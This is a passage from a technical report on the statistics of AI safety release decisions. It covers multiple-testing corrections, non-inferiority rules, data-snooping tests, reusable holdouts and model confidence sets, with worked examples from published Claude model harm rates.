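Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to the 36 possible comparisons among nine models on a public knowledge test. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were significant when tested individually but not after the correction.

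A strong result can stay significant even after correction for many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher harm rate than Claude Mythos 5 on requests about disordered eating. If Anthropic's ± values are 95% half-widths, the p-value for that difference is about 0.0002, which is low enough to stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests.

### Which claims need a correction

Whether a developer should correct for the number of categories depends on what it wants to claim.

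| Claim about the candidate | Evidence required | Correction across categories |
|---|---|---|
| Less harmful on average | One test, with weights fixed in advance | None |
| Less harmful in at least one category | Any one of the tests succeeds | Bonferroni or Holm |
| Less harmful in the categories named | The test for each named category succeeds | Holm, or Benjamini–Hochberg if a few errors are tolerable |
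| Not worse in any category by more than the margin | Every test succeeds | None |

The second claim needs a correction because every extra category gives the developer another chance to find an improvement by luck. Extra categories only make the last claim harder to establish. If the candidate is unacceptable, it is worse than the incumbent by more than the margin in at least one category. To be released, it must pass the non-inferiority test in that category, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the tests in the other categories too cannot increase this probability, however the categories are related. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test.

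Feng and colleagues' criterion for medical software requires an update to be non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. Only the second requirement needs a correction for multiple testing.

The no-detected-harm rule blocks a candidate only if a test shows a significant worsening. With 32 categories and a Bonferroni correction, a worsening in any one category counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0016. The correction reduces false alarms about safe candidates but makes it easier for harmful ones to pass.

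Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 512 items per category and a margin of 2 points. The harmful candidate was 2.2 points worse than the incumbent in one category and 8 points better in all the others. They also simulated an acceptable candidate that was 1 point better in every category. The table shows how often each rule led to a release.

| Categories | Harmful candidate, no detected harm | Harmful candidate, non-inferiority | Acceptable candidate, non-inferiority |
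|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 2.9% | 96% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 2.6% | 69% |
| 32 | 99.7% | 2.6% | 24% |

The 99.7% figure is so high partly because the candidate was only 0.2 points past the margin, a difference that hardly any test of this size could detect. If the candidate were instead 4 points worse in the affected category, an uncorrected alarm would miss the regression about 26% of the time, and an alarm corrected for 32 categories would miss it about 76% of the time, by a normal approximation. The correction therefore also makes the alarm more likely to miss regressions that a developer would want to catch.

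The last column shows that the non-inferiority rule can block an acceptable candidate. The candidate has to pass every test, and with 32 categories it is likely to fail at least one by bad luck. An unnecessary Bonferroni correction makes this much worse. It reduced the acceptable candidate's chance of release from 69% to 16% with eight categories and from 24% to almost zero with 32. Using more items helps, and with 2,048 per category the candidate nearly always passed all 32 tests without a correction. Dependence between categories can also help, because a candidate that is lucky in one category then tends to be lucky in the others. When the categories shared all their randomness, the acceptable candidate was released 96% of the time with the 512-item test.

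A developer can allow for this by planning larger tests. To have an 80% chance of passing all 16 independent tests, an unchanged candidate needs about a 98.6% chance of passing each one, which takes 2.4 times as many items per test as an 80% chance. With a 2-point margin, the earlier calculation gave about 3,000 child-safety conversations per version. Sixteen such categories would need about 7,250 conversations each, or 116,000 in total per version.

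### Does correction hide real regressions?

A safety team might object to any correction for multiple testing because it makes a real regression harder to detect. A developer could even reduce its own chance of detecting one by adding categories in which nobody expects a change.

This objection is correct when the developer releases any candidate that does not set off an alarm. But dropping the correction is not enough to fix that rule. With 16 categories, uncorrected alarms would block more than half of the candidates that are exactly as safe as the incumbent, and the rule would still release harmful candidates when the test was too small to detect the harm. The non-inferiority rule avoids both problems because it needs no correction and a small test makes a candidate less likely to pass.

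Uncorrected alarms are still useful for deciding where to look. When a category triggers one, the developer can retest it with fresh items instead of blocking the release. If each test has a 5% false positive rate, an unchanged category fails both only 0.25% of the time, so the chance that any of 16 fails both is about 4%. But the developer also has to detect a real regression twice. If each test has 80% power, together they have 64%, so both need to be somewhat larger. Benjamini–Hochberg is another reasonable way to choose categories to investigate, since a few false leads take only some of the engineers' time.

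The objection is much weaker for claims of improvement, because the number of items needed rises slowly with the number of tests. To keep 80% power with a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests, a developer needs about 2.3 times as many items as it would without the correction. For 1,000 tests, it needs about 3.6 times as many.

### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

Searching through checkpoints requires a correction even under the non-inferiority rule, because the developer can release any checkpoint that passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 checkpoints that were all slightly worse than the margin allowed. Each had less than a 4% chance of passing. Without a correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of the simulations, so the developer would have released a model that should have failed. Dividing the 5% significance level by 100 reduced that share to 3.0%. The developer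 does not have to divide the level again by the number of categories.

Two other methods avoid dividing the 5%. The developer can fix the order of the checkpoints in advance, test them one by one at the 5% level, and stop at the first failure. Or it can choose one checkpoint using a separate set of development items and test only that one on new items.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the checkpoints are similar, as checkpoints from the same training run often are. If 20 comparisons with the incumbent have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the best checkpoint needs to be only about 2.2 standard errors better than the incumbent to be significant, but Bonferroni requires 2.8. Economists often try thousands of forecasting models on the same historical data, so they developed methods that account for this correlation.

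White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, introduced a test of whether the best model found in a search is really better than a benchmark. To apply it to checkpoints, with the incumbent as the benchmark, a developer would do the following:

1. For each checkpoint, calculate the average improvement, which is the incumbent's loss minus the checkpoint's loss, averaged over the n items.
2. Multiply the largest of these averages by √n.
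3. Draw n items at random from the test, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for every checkpoint. If the items come in clusters, draw whole clusters.
4. Recalculate each checkpoint's average improvement on the draw and subtract its original average. Multiply the largest result by √n.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of the repetitions in which the result is at least as large as the one in step 2.

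Subtracting the original averages shows how large the best improvement would look by chance if every checkpoint were exactly as good as the incumbent. Using the same draw for every checkpoint preserves the correlations between them, so adding 20 near-copies barely increases the correction for choosing among many checkpoints.

White tried the method on 3,654 models that forecast daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. The best model correctly predicted whether the market would rise or fall on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for a simple benchmark. If White had tested only that model, the p-value would have been 0.0036. After accounting for the search, it was 0.204. A Bonferroni correction would have given a p-value of 1. Many of the 3,654 models made similar forecasts, so the search raised the p-value about as much as a search through about 60 independent models would have.

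The calculation can also be updated during a search. To add a checkpoint, the developer needs the best result so far, the largest value from each repetition, and the same random draws, but not the item-level results for earlier checkpoints. Different teams could therefore add to the same calculation. In White's search, the p-value fell whenever a new best model appeared and otherwise rose slowly.

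White considered whether testing more and more models would eventually make a real improvement impossible to detect. For a fixed number of models, the p-value of a truly better model tends to zero as the data grow. White expected the same to hold as the number of models grows, if their variety is limited, but did not prove it.

### Hansen's improvements and the stepwise method

Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability, published in 2005, addresses two weaknesses in White's method, one of which is that it compares averages without allowing for how noisy each one is. *AFE Week 4 handout*, a set of lecture slides, warns that a bad model with high variance can mask a good one with low variance.

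Suppose a developer compares two checkpoints with an incumbent that has a harm rate of 3%. The late checkpoint's results differ from the incumbent's on 3% of items. The early checkpoint has a harm rate of 30%, and its failures are unrelated to the incumbent's. The early checkpoint's loss differentials then have a standard deviation almost three times as large as the late one's. White's test applies the same threshold to both checkpoints' average differentials, and the early checkpoint's noise largely determines that threshold. To be significant, the late checkpoint would have to be at least 4.6 of its own standard errors better than the incumbent, instead of 1.6 if the developer had tested it alone. Hansen's test divides each average by its own standard error, so a noisy checkpoint no longer dominates the threshold.

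The other weakness is that White's calculation treats every checkpoint as if it were as good as the incumbent, even one that is obviously worse. A developer that included many failed experiments would therefore have more trouble showing that its best checkpoint was an improvement. Hansen's test instead leaves a checkpoint at its observed average if that average is worse than the incumbent's by more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, which is 1.9 for 400 items. Such a checkpoint hardly ever produces the largest value in a repetition, so the early checkpoint in the example would have almost no effect on the result. Hansen's test is therefore the better choice when the search includes early or experimental checkpoints.

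Both tests assess only whether the best model in the search beats the benchmark. A developer may want to know which checkpoints are safer than the incumbent, so that it can choose the most capable of them. Romano and Wolf extended White's method to identify which models beat the benchmark in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, a 2003 working paper published in a journal in 2005.

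The analyst first uses the resampled maxima to set one cut-off and selects every checkpoint above it. The analyst then recalculates the cut-off for the remaining checkpoints and repeats the process until no more pass. The cut-off falls because fewer checkpoints remain. With 20 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.5, it starts at about 2.65 standard errors. If ten pass, it drops to 2.45 for the others, so a checkpoint that is 2.5 standard errors better than the incumbent passes in the second step.

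Romano and Wolf tested whether any of 100 large companies' shares had earned more over ten years than their exposure to the market would explain. Keeping the family-wise error rate at 10%, they found three such shares in the first step and two more in the second. When they divided each estimate by its standard error, as Hansen does, they found six in the first step and none later. Only two shares were on both lists, so dividing by the standard error can also change which models an analyst identifies as better. Romano and Wolf recommend dividing, partly because leaving the estimates undivided produced too many false findings in their simulations of data with dependence over time.

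The stepwise method also has a guarantee that suits a release decision. White proved that the error rate is controlled when no model is better than the benchmark, and Romano and Wolf proved it for any mixture of better and worse models, provided the sample is large. A developer could add its non-inferiority margin to every checkpoint's improvement before applying the method. The chance of listing any checkpoint that is worse than the benchmark by more than the margin would then be about 5% or less, and the developer could release whichever listed checkpoint was most useful.

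Software for these methods is available, since arch's *References* page lists the papers by White, Hansen, and Romano and Wolf among the sources for its Python module. The methods' main limitation for safety tests is that they rely on resampling, which works badly when failures are few. Exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction are more reliable in that case.

Holding back some items for a final test can work just as well as these methods. Suppose a developer uses half its items to choose from 20 checkpoints and the other half to test the winner. The final test has a cut-off of 1.645 standard errors, but halving the items makes each standard error 41% larger, so the cut-off is equivalent to 2.3 standard errors on the full set. Testing all 20 checkpoints on the full set has a higher cut-off, 2.65, when the correlation is 0.5. When the correlation is 0.9, that cut-off falls to about 2.2 and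 splitting no longer has the advantage. Splitting also makes the choice of checkpoint less reliable, because it is based on half as many items.

### Using the same test again

The corrections for search assume that the test items did not influence the checkpoints. Suppose engineers see that a model failed 12 of 400 items, add similar examples to its training data, and run the same test again. The next version may do better on those 12 items without becoming safer on new ones. No correction for the number of checkpoints can fix this, because the 400 items are no longer a fair sample.

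Even without retraining, choosing items by their past results can create a false improvement. In the earlier example, the incumbent fails each of 40 dangerous items 30% of the time, so one run produces about 12 failures. If a developer makes a new test from those 12 items and keeps the incumbent's old answers, the incumbent's harm rate is 100%, while an identical model would fail only about 30% of the items. Rerunning the incumbent on the new test removes this bias.

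The most reliable solution is to use fresh items for the release decision and keep them from the people training the model. Zhang and colleagues treat a failed release test as the end of the attempt. If the developer repairs the model and tries again, it needs new items or a valid plan for repeated testing made in advance. Each new attempt is also another chance to release a harmful model by luck, so they suggest dividing the 5% among the attempts, for example by testing each at the 1% level if the developer expects up to five.

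New test items are expensive, but a reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, can make them last longer. The developer keeps one set of items visible to engineers and another hidden. When engineers want a score, software calculates it on both sets. If the two scores are close, the software returns only the score from the visible set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. Engineers therefore learn little about the hidden items unless they have begun to overfit the visible ones. The developer has to replace the hidden set after the scores have differed this much a certain number of times. The added noise is a serious drawback for rare harms, because noise of half a percentage point could hide a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

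Checking the results while a test is still running, and stopping as soon as they are significant, raises the false positive rate. If there is no real difference between the versions, a developer who runs a two-sided test after each of five equal batches of items will get a significant result about 14% of the time instead of 5%. With ten batches, the rate is about 19%.

Some tests remain valid no matter when the developer decides to stop. A simple one for paired yes-or-no verdicts starts with a score of 1. The developer multiplies the score by 1.5 each time only the candidate fails an item, and by 0.5 each time only the incumbent fails. If the candidate is no worse on items of this kind, the expected multiplier is at most 1, and a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 then implies that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check the score after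 every item and conclude that the candidate is worse if the score reaches 20.

This flexibility makes the test less sensitive. If every disagreement counts against the candidate, the score takes eight disagreements to reach 20, while a one-sided exact McNemar test with a fixed number of items needs only five. Strong evidence can still reach 20. In OpenAI's Codex test, suppose no task drew a serious flag for both versions, so that 73 tasks counted against GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 against GPT-6 Astra. With the multipliers set to test for an improvement, the final score would be about 420. If the tasks are independent, OpenAI could have checked the results after every task and its evidence of an improvement would still hold. The method does not protect against retraining on the items, and a new candidate needs a new test.

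When a developer has no fresh items at all, it can still separate the data that choose an update from the data that judge it. Sunaryono does this with BRIDGE, published in October 2026, which decides whether to accept one update chosen from many:

1. Divide the labelled data into three parts. Choose the best update using two parts and compare it with the current model on the third.
2. Repeat this so that each part serves once as the judge, and combine the three sets of results.
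3. Resample the combined results 20,000 times and calculate the improvement each time.
4. Accept the update only if the improvement exceeds 0.5 points in at least about 95% of the resamples. If so, choose the final update again using all three parts.

Sunaryono compared BRIDGE with the common rule of accepting any update that scores higher on the validation data. On 11 datasets not used to design BRIDGE, 19.1% of the updates accepted under the common rule were no better than the current model on separate data, compared with 1.1% of those accepted under BRIDGE. On 12 medical prediction tasks, the share was 20.0% under the common rule and zero under BRIDGE.

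These results are for conventional classifiers, and most of the choices were among 173 combinations of models and decision thresholds. The procedure would transfer most easily to a developer choosing among existing checkpoints, who could repeat the choice on each part of the data without retraining. It would not help if the engineers had already used the items to guide training. The final update can also differ from the ones that BRIDGE evaluated, so the 95% in step 4 is not a confidence level for the update that users get.

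BRIDGE's margin also requires an improvement of more than half a point, whereas a non-inferiority margin allows a limited worsening. An update that made a model more capable and left its safety unchanged would usually fail. To use BRIDGE for such updates, a developer would have to replace the required improvement with the largest worsening it would accept, and then check how often the revised rule accepted harmful updates.

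## Sets of models that the data cannot separate

The tests for searching through checkpoints look for a model that beats a benchmark, usually the incumbent. A developer with ten new checkpoints may have no obvious benchmark among them, and the data may be too weak to identify the best one. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) proposed a method that returns a set of models instead of one. The set can range from a single model, when the data are informative, to every model the developer started with, when they are not.

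Economists use the method widely. A limited search found no published use of it on safety tests of language models.

### How the method builds the set

Let μ_ij be the expected loss of model i minus the expected loss of model j on items from the population. The set of truly best models contains every model i for which μ_ij is zero or less for every other model j. It has one member unless there is a tie for the lowest expected loss. The method is meant to use the test results to build a set that contains all the truly best models with a stated probability, such as 95%.

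The procedure tests whether all the models are equally good. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the worst-looking model and tests again. Hansen and colleagues offer two statistics for the test, each of which divides a difference in average loss by its standard error.

- **Range statistic:** the largest absolute value of t_ij over all pairs of models, where t_ij is the Diebold–Mariano statistic for models i and j. If the test rejects equality, the analyst removes the worse model of that pair.
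- **Maximum statistic:** each model's average loss minus the average over all the models still in the set, divided by the standard error of that difference. The analyst takes the largest value and removes the model that produced it.

For a safety test, the procedure with the range statistic would be:

1. Record every model's loss on every item, and start with all the models in the set.
2. Draw clusters of items at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original test. Keep all the items in each drawn cluster and use the same draw for every model. Do this at least 1,000 times.
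3. For each pair of models, calculate the average loss differential on the original test. Its standard deviation across the draws is the standard error. Divide the first by the second to get t_ij, and find the largest absolute value.
4. In each draw, recalculate every pair's average differential, subtract the original average and divide by the standard error. Record the largest absolute value.
5. The p-value is the share of draws in which the value from step 4 is at least as large as the one from step 3.
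6. If the p-value is below 5%, remove the model with the largest t_ij and go back to step 3 with the others. Otherwise stop. The models that remain are the 95% model confidence set.

Step 4 subtracts the original averages for the same reason that White's test does. In step 2, economists draw blocks of consecutive months instead of clusters. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, resampled clusters of prompts to calculate its confidence intervals. In each of 2,000 draws, it picked original prompts at random and kept all of each prompt's translations and templated versions together.

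The rule for removing a model has to match the test. A test that adds up many small differences can reject equality without showing which model caused the rejection. With the range and maximum statistics, the rule removes the model that caused the rejection.

Each model also gets a p-value, which is the largest from any test up to and including the one that would remove it. In an example from the paper, the first six tests have p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.04. The sixth model's p-value is 0.07, not 0.04, because at the 5% level the procedure would have stopped at the fifth test, before reaching the sixth. A reader can find the set for any confidence level by keeping the models whose p-values are at or above the cut-off. As with an ordinary p-value, a model's p-value is not the probability that the model is the best.

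### What the 95% means

Hansen and colleagues prove that, as the number of observations grows, the set contains every truly best model with probability at least 95%, and the probability that it contains any given inferior model falls to zero.

Errors do not build up over repeated tests at the 5% level here, because the procedure stops the first time a test fails to reject equality. With enough data, it removes the inferior models first. A best model is therefore at risk of removal only when all the remaining models are equally good, and the test then wrongly rejects equality at most 5% of the time.

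The 95% applies when several models tie for best. If a single model is best, the chance that the set contains it approaches 100%. Bauer points out that an analyst doesn't know which case applies.

The proof is about large samples, but the method also did well in simulations with 250 observations. When 100 models were all equally good, the 90% set contained all of them about 88% of the time. In another simulation, the models' expected losses were evenly spaced, with the worst 0.32 standard deviations of a single loss above the best. The set contained the best model about 97% of the time. On average it kept 60 of the 100 models when their losses were unrelated, but only 15 when the correlation between losses was 0.95. Pairing gives the same benefit when comparing two versions, and a developer gets it here by running every checkpoint on the same items.

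### Nineteen forecasts of inflation

Hansen and colleagues applied the method to 19 ways of forecasting US consumer prices. Economists had disagreed about whether the Phillips curve, which predicts inflation from unemployment, forecasts better than assuming no change in inflation. James Stock and Mark Watson concluded in 1999 that it did, and Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian concluded in 2001 that it did not. The table gives the root mean squared error and the p-value for four of the forecasts.

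| Forecast based on | Error, 1970–83 | p-value | Error, 1984–96 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's inflation | 3.29 | 0.001 | 2.14 | 0.12 |
| The past year's inflation | 2.80 | 0.006 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Unemployment (Phillips curve) | 2.64 | 0.03 | 1.39 | 0.74 |
| Building permits | 2.11 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.58 |

Stock and Watson used last month's inflation as their no-change forecast, while Atkeson and Ohanian used the past year's. In the later period, the Phillips curve had a much smaller error than the last-month forecast but a larger error than the past-year forecast, so the disagreement came largely from the choice of benchmark. Whether Claude Fable 5.1 looks better or worse likewise depends on which incumbent it is compared with.

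The 75% set contained seven of the 19 forecasts in the first period and 18 in the second. It grew because inflation was calmer after 1984, so the data contained less information about which forecast was better, not because the forecasts had become equally good. The one forecast excluded in the second period, which was based on last month's inflation, had an error 77% larger than that of the best forecast. Even so, the more usual 90% set included all 19.

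### Five Claude models on single requests

Anthropic's September 2026 results for single harmful requests give harm rates of 5.33% for Fable 5.1, 3.66% for Opus 5, 3.33% for Sonnet 5, 3.06% for Fable 5 and 2.91% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't publish results for individual prompts, which the bootstrap needs. The table instead uses the range statistic, treating the five rates as independent and normally distributed. It covers both possible meanings of the ± that Anthropic attaches to each rate.

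| Models still in the set | Next to leave | Largest gap, if ± is a 95% half-width | p-value | Largest gap, if ± is one standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Fable 5.1 | 6.3 standard errors | under 0.0001 | 3.2 standard errors | 0.01 |
| Four | Opus 5 | 5.7 | under 0.0001 | 2.9 | 0.02 |
| Three | Sonnet 5 | 3.3 | 0.003 | 1.7 | 0.21 |
| Two | Fable 5 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.61 |

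The ± is probably a 95% half-width, in which case the 95% set contains Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If it is one standard error, the set also contains Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 drop out either way. The maximum statistic gives the same two sets.

Assuming independence could make the standard errors too large or too small. The models probably answered many of the same prompts, which would make the true standard errors of the differences between them smaller. If ± is one standard error, a correlation of a little over 0.5 between Sonnet 5's and Mythos 5's scores would be enough to remove Sonnet 5 from the set. Clustering by prompt would make the true standard errors larger. In the worst case described earlier, with about 3,900 independent results per model, Fable 5.1 would still drop out, but the other four would stay.

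### One model under two names

The two models in the smaller set, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, appear to be the same model. Anthropic described them as "the same underlying model", released with different safeguards, when it launched them in June. The names could still have referred to different systems in this test, because Anthropic (2026) tested Mythos 5 without safeguards or Fable 5 with them, depending on the context.

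Two details suggest that the safeguards were off here. Anthropic writes that it ran the evaluations in this chapter of the September card without its additional production safeguards. Active safeguards would also probably have made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests than Mythos 5, but it refused slightly fewer (0.01% against 0.03%). The 0.15-point gap between their harm rates is therefore almost certainly noise.

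The June card allows the same check on other tests. The standard errors below assume that each ± is a 95% half-width.

| Test, without a system prompt | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | 96.94% | 97.09% | 1.0 |
| Single requests, suicide and self-harm | 99.34% | 99.67% | 1.7 |
| Single requests, disordered eating | 97.88% | 97.88% | 0 |
| Conversations, child safety | 88% | 89% | 0.3 |
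| Conversations, suicide and self-harm | 58% | 54% | 0.4 |

None of these gaps is significant, as we would expect from a single set of weights, but they show how far a score can move by chance. The model's scores under its two names differed by four points in conversations about suicide and self-harm. On single requests about the same subject, its failure rate was twice as high under one name as under the other.

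Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights. An analyst who ignored this and ran a Bayesian analysis with flat priors would be making a serious mistake, and would find an 84% probability that Mythos 5 has a lower harm rate than Fable 5 on single harmful requests. The model confidence set handles this case better because it allows for ties and keeps both names.

Anthropic's June and September cards give identical figures for the two models on single harmful requests, including the ± values. Random sampling would be unlikely to reproduce both rates to two decimal places, so Anthropic probably reused the June results. If it changed the prompts or the grader in the meantime, part of Fable 5.1's apparent decline could come from that change.

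### Are the models in the set equally safe?

A model stays in a model confidence set if the test fails to show that it is worse, so it is wrong to call the members "equally safe models". A bad test keeps nearly every model in the set.

In Anthropic's longer conversations about child safety, the five models behaved inappropriately between 11% and 16% of the time. If the ± values are 95% half-widths, the largest gap is 1.3 standard errors and the first test has a p-value of about 0.7, so all five models stay in the set. To be removed, Fable 5.1 would have had to fail about 11 points more often than Mythos 5, or about twice as often. A company could truthfully announce that its new model belongs to the set of models that may be the safest, and a test of only 20 conversations would have made it even easier for the model to qualify.

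Rare harms make models even harder to separate. If no model fails any item, they all stay in the set, whether the test had ten items or 10,000. Bauer found in simulations that the model confidence set has the same weaknesses as the Diebold–Mariano test when financial losses are extreme, so it can exclude the better model and keep the worse one.

A model in the set can also be unsafe, because the method compares only the models the developer includes. If a developer compares five unsafe models, the best of them still has a good chance of staying in the set.

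A developer could make a stronger claim with a set of models that are each shown to be close to the best. To build this set, the developer chooses a margin M in advance and includes a model only if the data show that its harm rate is at most M above that of every other model. This applies the non-inferiority rule to each comparison with another model. The table shows the smallest margin at which each Claude model would qualify, using one-sided tests at the 5% level and the same assumptions as before.

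| | Single requests: in the confidence set? | Smallest margin | Child-safety conversations: in the confidence set? | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Yes | 0.1 points | Yes | 4.9 points |
| Fable 5 | Yes | 0.4 | Yes | 6.9 |
| Sonnet 5 | No | 0.6 | Yes | 5.9 |
| Opus 5 | No | 1.0 | Yes | 8.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | No | 3.1 | Yes | 11.6 |

With a margin of 2 points for child safety, the confidence set contains all five models and the close-to-best set contains none. Even Mythos 5, which had the best score, can't be shown to be within 2 points of Fable 5, although the two share weights. A developer can tell from the empty set that the test was too small, but could easily mistake the full set for good news.

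The two sets also disagree when the test is large. With a margin of 1 point for single requests, the close-to-best set includes Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, although the data show that both are worse than Mythos 5. A large enough test would remove every model except the best from the set of models that might be the best, however small the differences. For a release decision, a developer usually cares more about whether a model is close enough to the best than whether it might be the best, so the close-to-best set is more useful.

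The 5% in this table applies to each model separately. To limit the chance of wrongly including one or more models to 5%, the developer would have to raise the cut-off from 1.645 to 2.24 standard errors. This would widen every margin and push Opus 5 just past 1 point.

### Comparisons with the best, and ranks

An older method, multiple comparisons with the best, also produces a set of possible winners. It keeps each model that is not significantly worse than its strongest rival. It makes all these comparisons at once, whereas the model confidence set removes one model at a time and lowers its cut-off as the set shrinks. On the five rates for single requests, the two methods keep the same models under both readings of the ±.

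*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 conference paper, applied multiple comparisons with the best to data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. In simulations that drew new prompts for six tasks, the model with the highest score was really the best 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% confidence sets of possible winners contained between 8 and 35 models. These tasks measure accuracy, and a safety test of similar size with few failures could produce even larger sets.

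Different versions of these sets have different guarantees. *Throwing Vines at the Wall* (2025), which uses a model confidence set to choose among statistical models of dependence between variables, guarantees only that each best model, taken separately, has a given chance of being in the set. If that chance is 95% and three models tie for best, the chance that all three are in the set could be as low as 85%. Hansen and colleagues' guarantee applies the 95% to all three together.

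A confidence interval for a model's rank gives information about the models outside the set as well. The method that Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use is simple. For each model, count how many others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse, with Holm's correction in each direction. If two of five models are significantly better and one is significantly worse, the model's rank is third or fourth. For Anthropic's single requests, with first place as the safest, this gives:

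| | Rank, if ± is a 95% half-width | Rank, if ± is one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Fable 5 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Opus 5 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Fable 5.1 | 5 | 5 |

On the child-safety conversations, every model's interval runs from 1 to 5.

Resampling the items, ranking the models each time and reporting the range of ranks is unreliable when some models tie. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, intervals made this way contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the method based on tests. An accidental gap between two equal models tends to reappear in the resamples, so one of them looks consistently better. The model confidence set avoids this by subtracting the original averages from the resampled ones before estimating how large a gap chance could produce.

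Neuhof and Benjamini warn that their intervals, which cover one model's rank at a time, are not enough when someone picks a model after seeing the ranking. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, construct intervals that cover all the models' ranks at once. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops rankings that remain valid no matter how often someone checks them, and tests them on 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

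Ranks suit public leaderboards better than release decisions because they ignore the size of the differences. Moving from first to third place could mean a rise of 0.1 points in the harm rate or a rise of 10.

### Several harms at once

All these methods need one loss per item, but a safety suite measures many harms. Suppose three checkpoints have the following true harm rates, and the test is large enough to measure them almost exactly.

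| | Help with cyberattacks | Encouraging self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Checkpoint B | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Checkpoint C | 1.5% | 1.5% |

If the developer builds a confidence set for each harm, the first set contains only A and the second only B. Neither set contains C, the checkpoint most people would probably choose.

With a single weighted loss, the developer would choose C unless it considered one harm more than seven times as important as the other. This is the simplest approach, and it produces the single loss that the method requires. However, a large improvement on a common, mild harm can hide worse performance on a rare, severe one. The developer also has to fix the weights before seeing the results, or it could choose weights that favour the checkpoint it already prefers.

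The developer could avoid choosing weights by removing a checkpoint only if another one beats it on every harm. Here this rule removes nothing, and it becomes less useful as the number of harms grows. It can also keep a model that does very badly on one measure. In Anthropic's results, Fable 5.1 had by far the highest harm rate on single requests, but the rule would keep it because it refused no harmless requests, so no other model beat it on both measures. The rule would remove Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, because Mythos 5 did better than each of them on both.

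Fable 5.1 gives 2.42 more harmful answers per 100 harmful requests than Mythos 5, and 0.03 fewer refusals per 100 harmless ones. If both kinds of request were equally common, a developer using a weighted loss would have to treat an unnecessary refusal as about 80 times as bad as a harmful answer to prefer Fable 5.1. If harmless requests were 80 times as common, the developer would only have to treat the two errors as equally bad. The weights therefore have to reflect how common each kind of request is as well as how bad each error is.

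A close-to-best set for each harm works better in the invented example. With a margin of 1 point for both harms, C is the only checkpoint in both sets. The developer doesn't have to put every harm on one scale, but when there are many harms, the developer again needs a large test for a good checkpoint to qualify on all of them.

*StepCOPS* (2026) is the closest published work to a model confidence set for language-model safety. It compares 24 candidates, which combine six checkpoints with two system prompts and two randomness settings. The test gives equal weight to safety, toxicity, truthfulness, refusals and factual accuracy. The paper's main conclusions must hold for the average and for each of the five areas, so a good average cannot hide a failure in one area. *StepCOPS* uses closed testing, in which an analyst accepts a claim about one candidate only after testing every combination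 of claims that includes it. Hansen and colleagues recommend the same principle for versions of their method in which the test doesn't identify the worst model by itself.

### Choosing a checkpoint or judging an update

With only two models, the range statistic is the absolute value of the ordinary paired statistic. The model confidence set contains both versions if the difference is not significant, and only the better one if it is. In the earlier example with 12 and 18 harmful answers, the unpaired p-value is 0.26, so both versions stay in the set. A developer comparing a single candidate with the incumbent therefore gains nothing from the method.

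Including other models can even make it harder to detect a difference between two versions. With 20 equally precise, independent results, two models have to differ by about 3.5 standard errors before the first test rejects equality, compared with 1.96 for a single pair. A candidate that was 2.5 standard errors worse than the incumbent would fail a two-version test but could stay in a set of 20 similar models. Including obviously bad models has much less effect, because the procedure removes them first and the cut-off then falls. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) likewise says that an ordinary interval is enough for a pair of models named in advance, but that calling one model the winner of a group requires a correction for the whole group.

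The method is more useful earlier, when a developer has to narrow down a list of checkpoints. It doesn't need a benchmark model for comparison. If the incumbent is on the list but not in the final set, something on the list is probably safer. The developer can discard the checkpoints outside the set and use capability or cost to choose among the rest. Choosing this way is reasonable only when the test is good enough to remove unsafe checkpoints. If all 20 stay because the test was small, choosing the most capable one ignores safety. Requiring the choice to come from the close-to-best set prevents this.

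The chosen checkpoint still needs a test against the incumbent on new items. If a developer picks the checkpoint with the lowest measured harm rate from 20 that are equally safe, and their results are independent, that rate will be about 1.9 standard errors too low on average. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives intervals for a winner's true performance that account for this bias, and another way to build a set of possible winners. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, the paper's set contained a single model by one of the two performance measures. The corrected interval is useful when there are no new items, but it covers only the winner, so the developer still needs to compare the winner with the incumbent.

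## What the numbers measure

A paired test or a model confidence set takes the recorded verdicts as given. If those verdicts favour one version for reasons other than safety, a larger test narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the bias.

### Graders that treat two versions differently

A grader's detection rate is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmful. Together they determine the harm rate that a developer observes:

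observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

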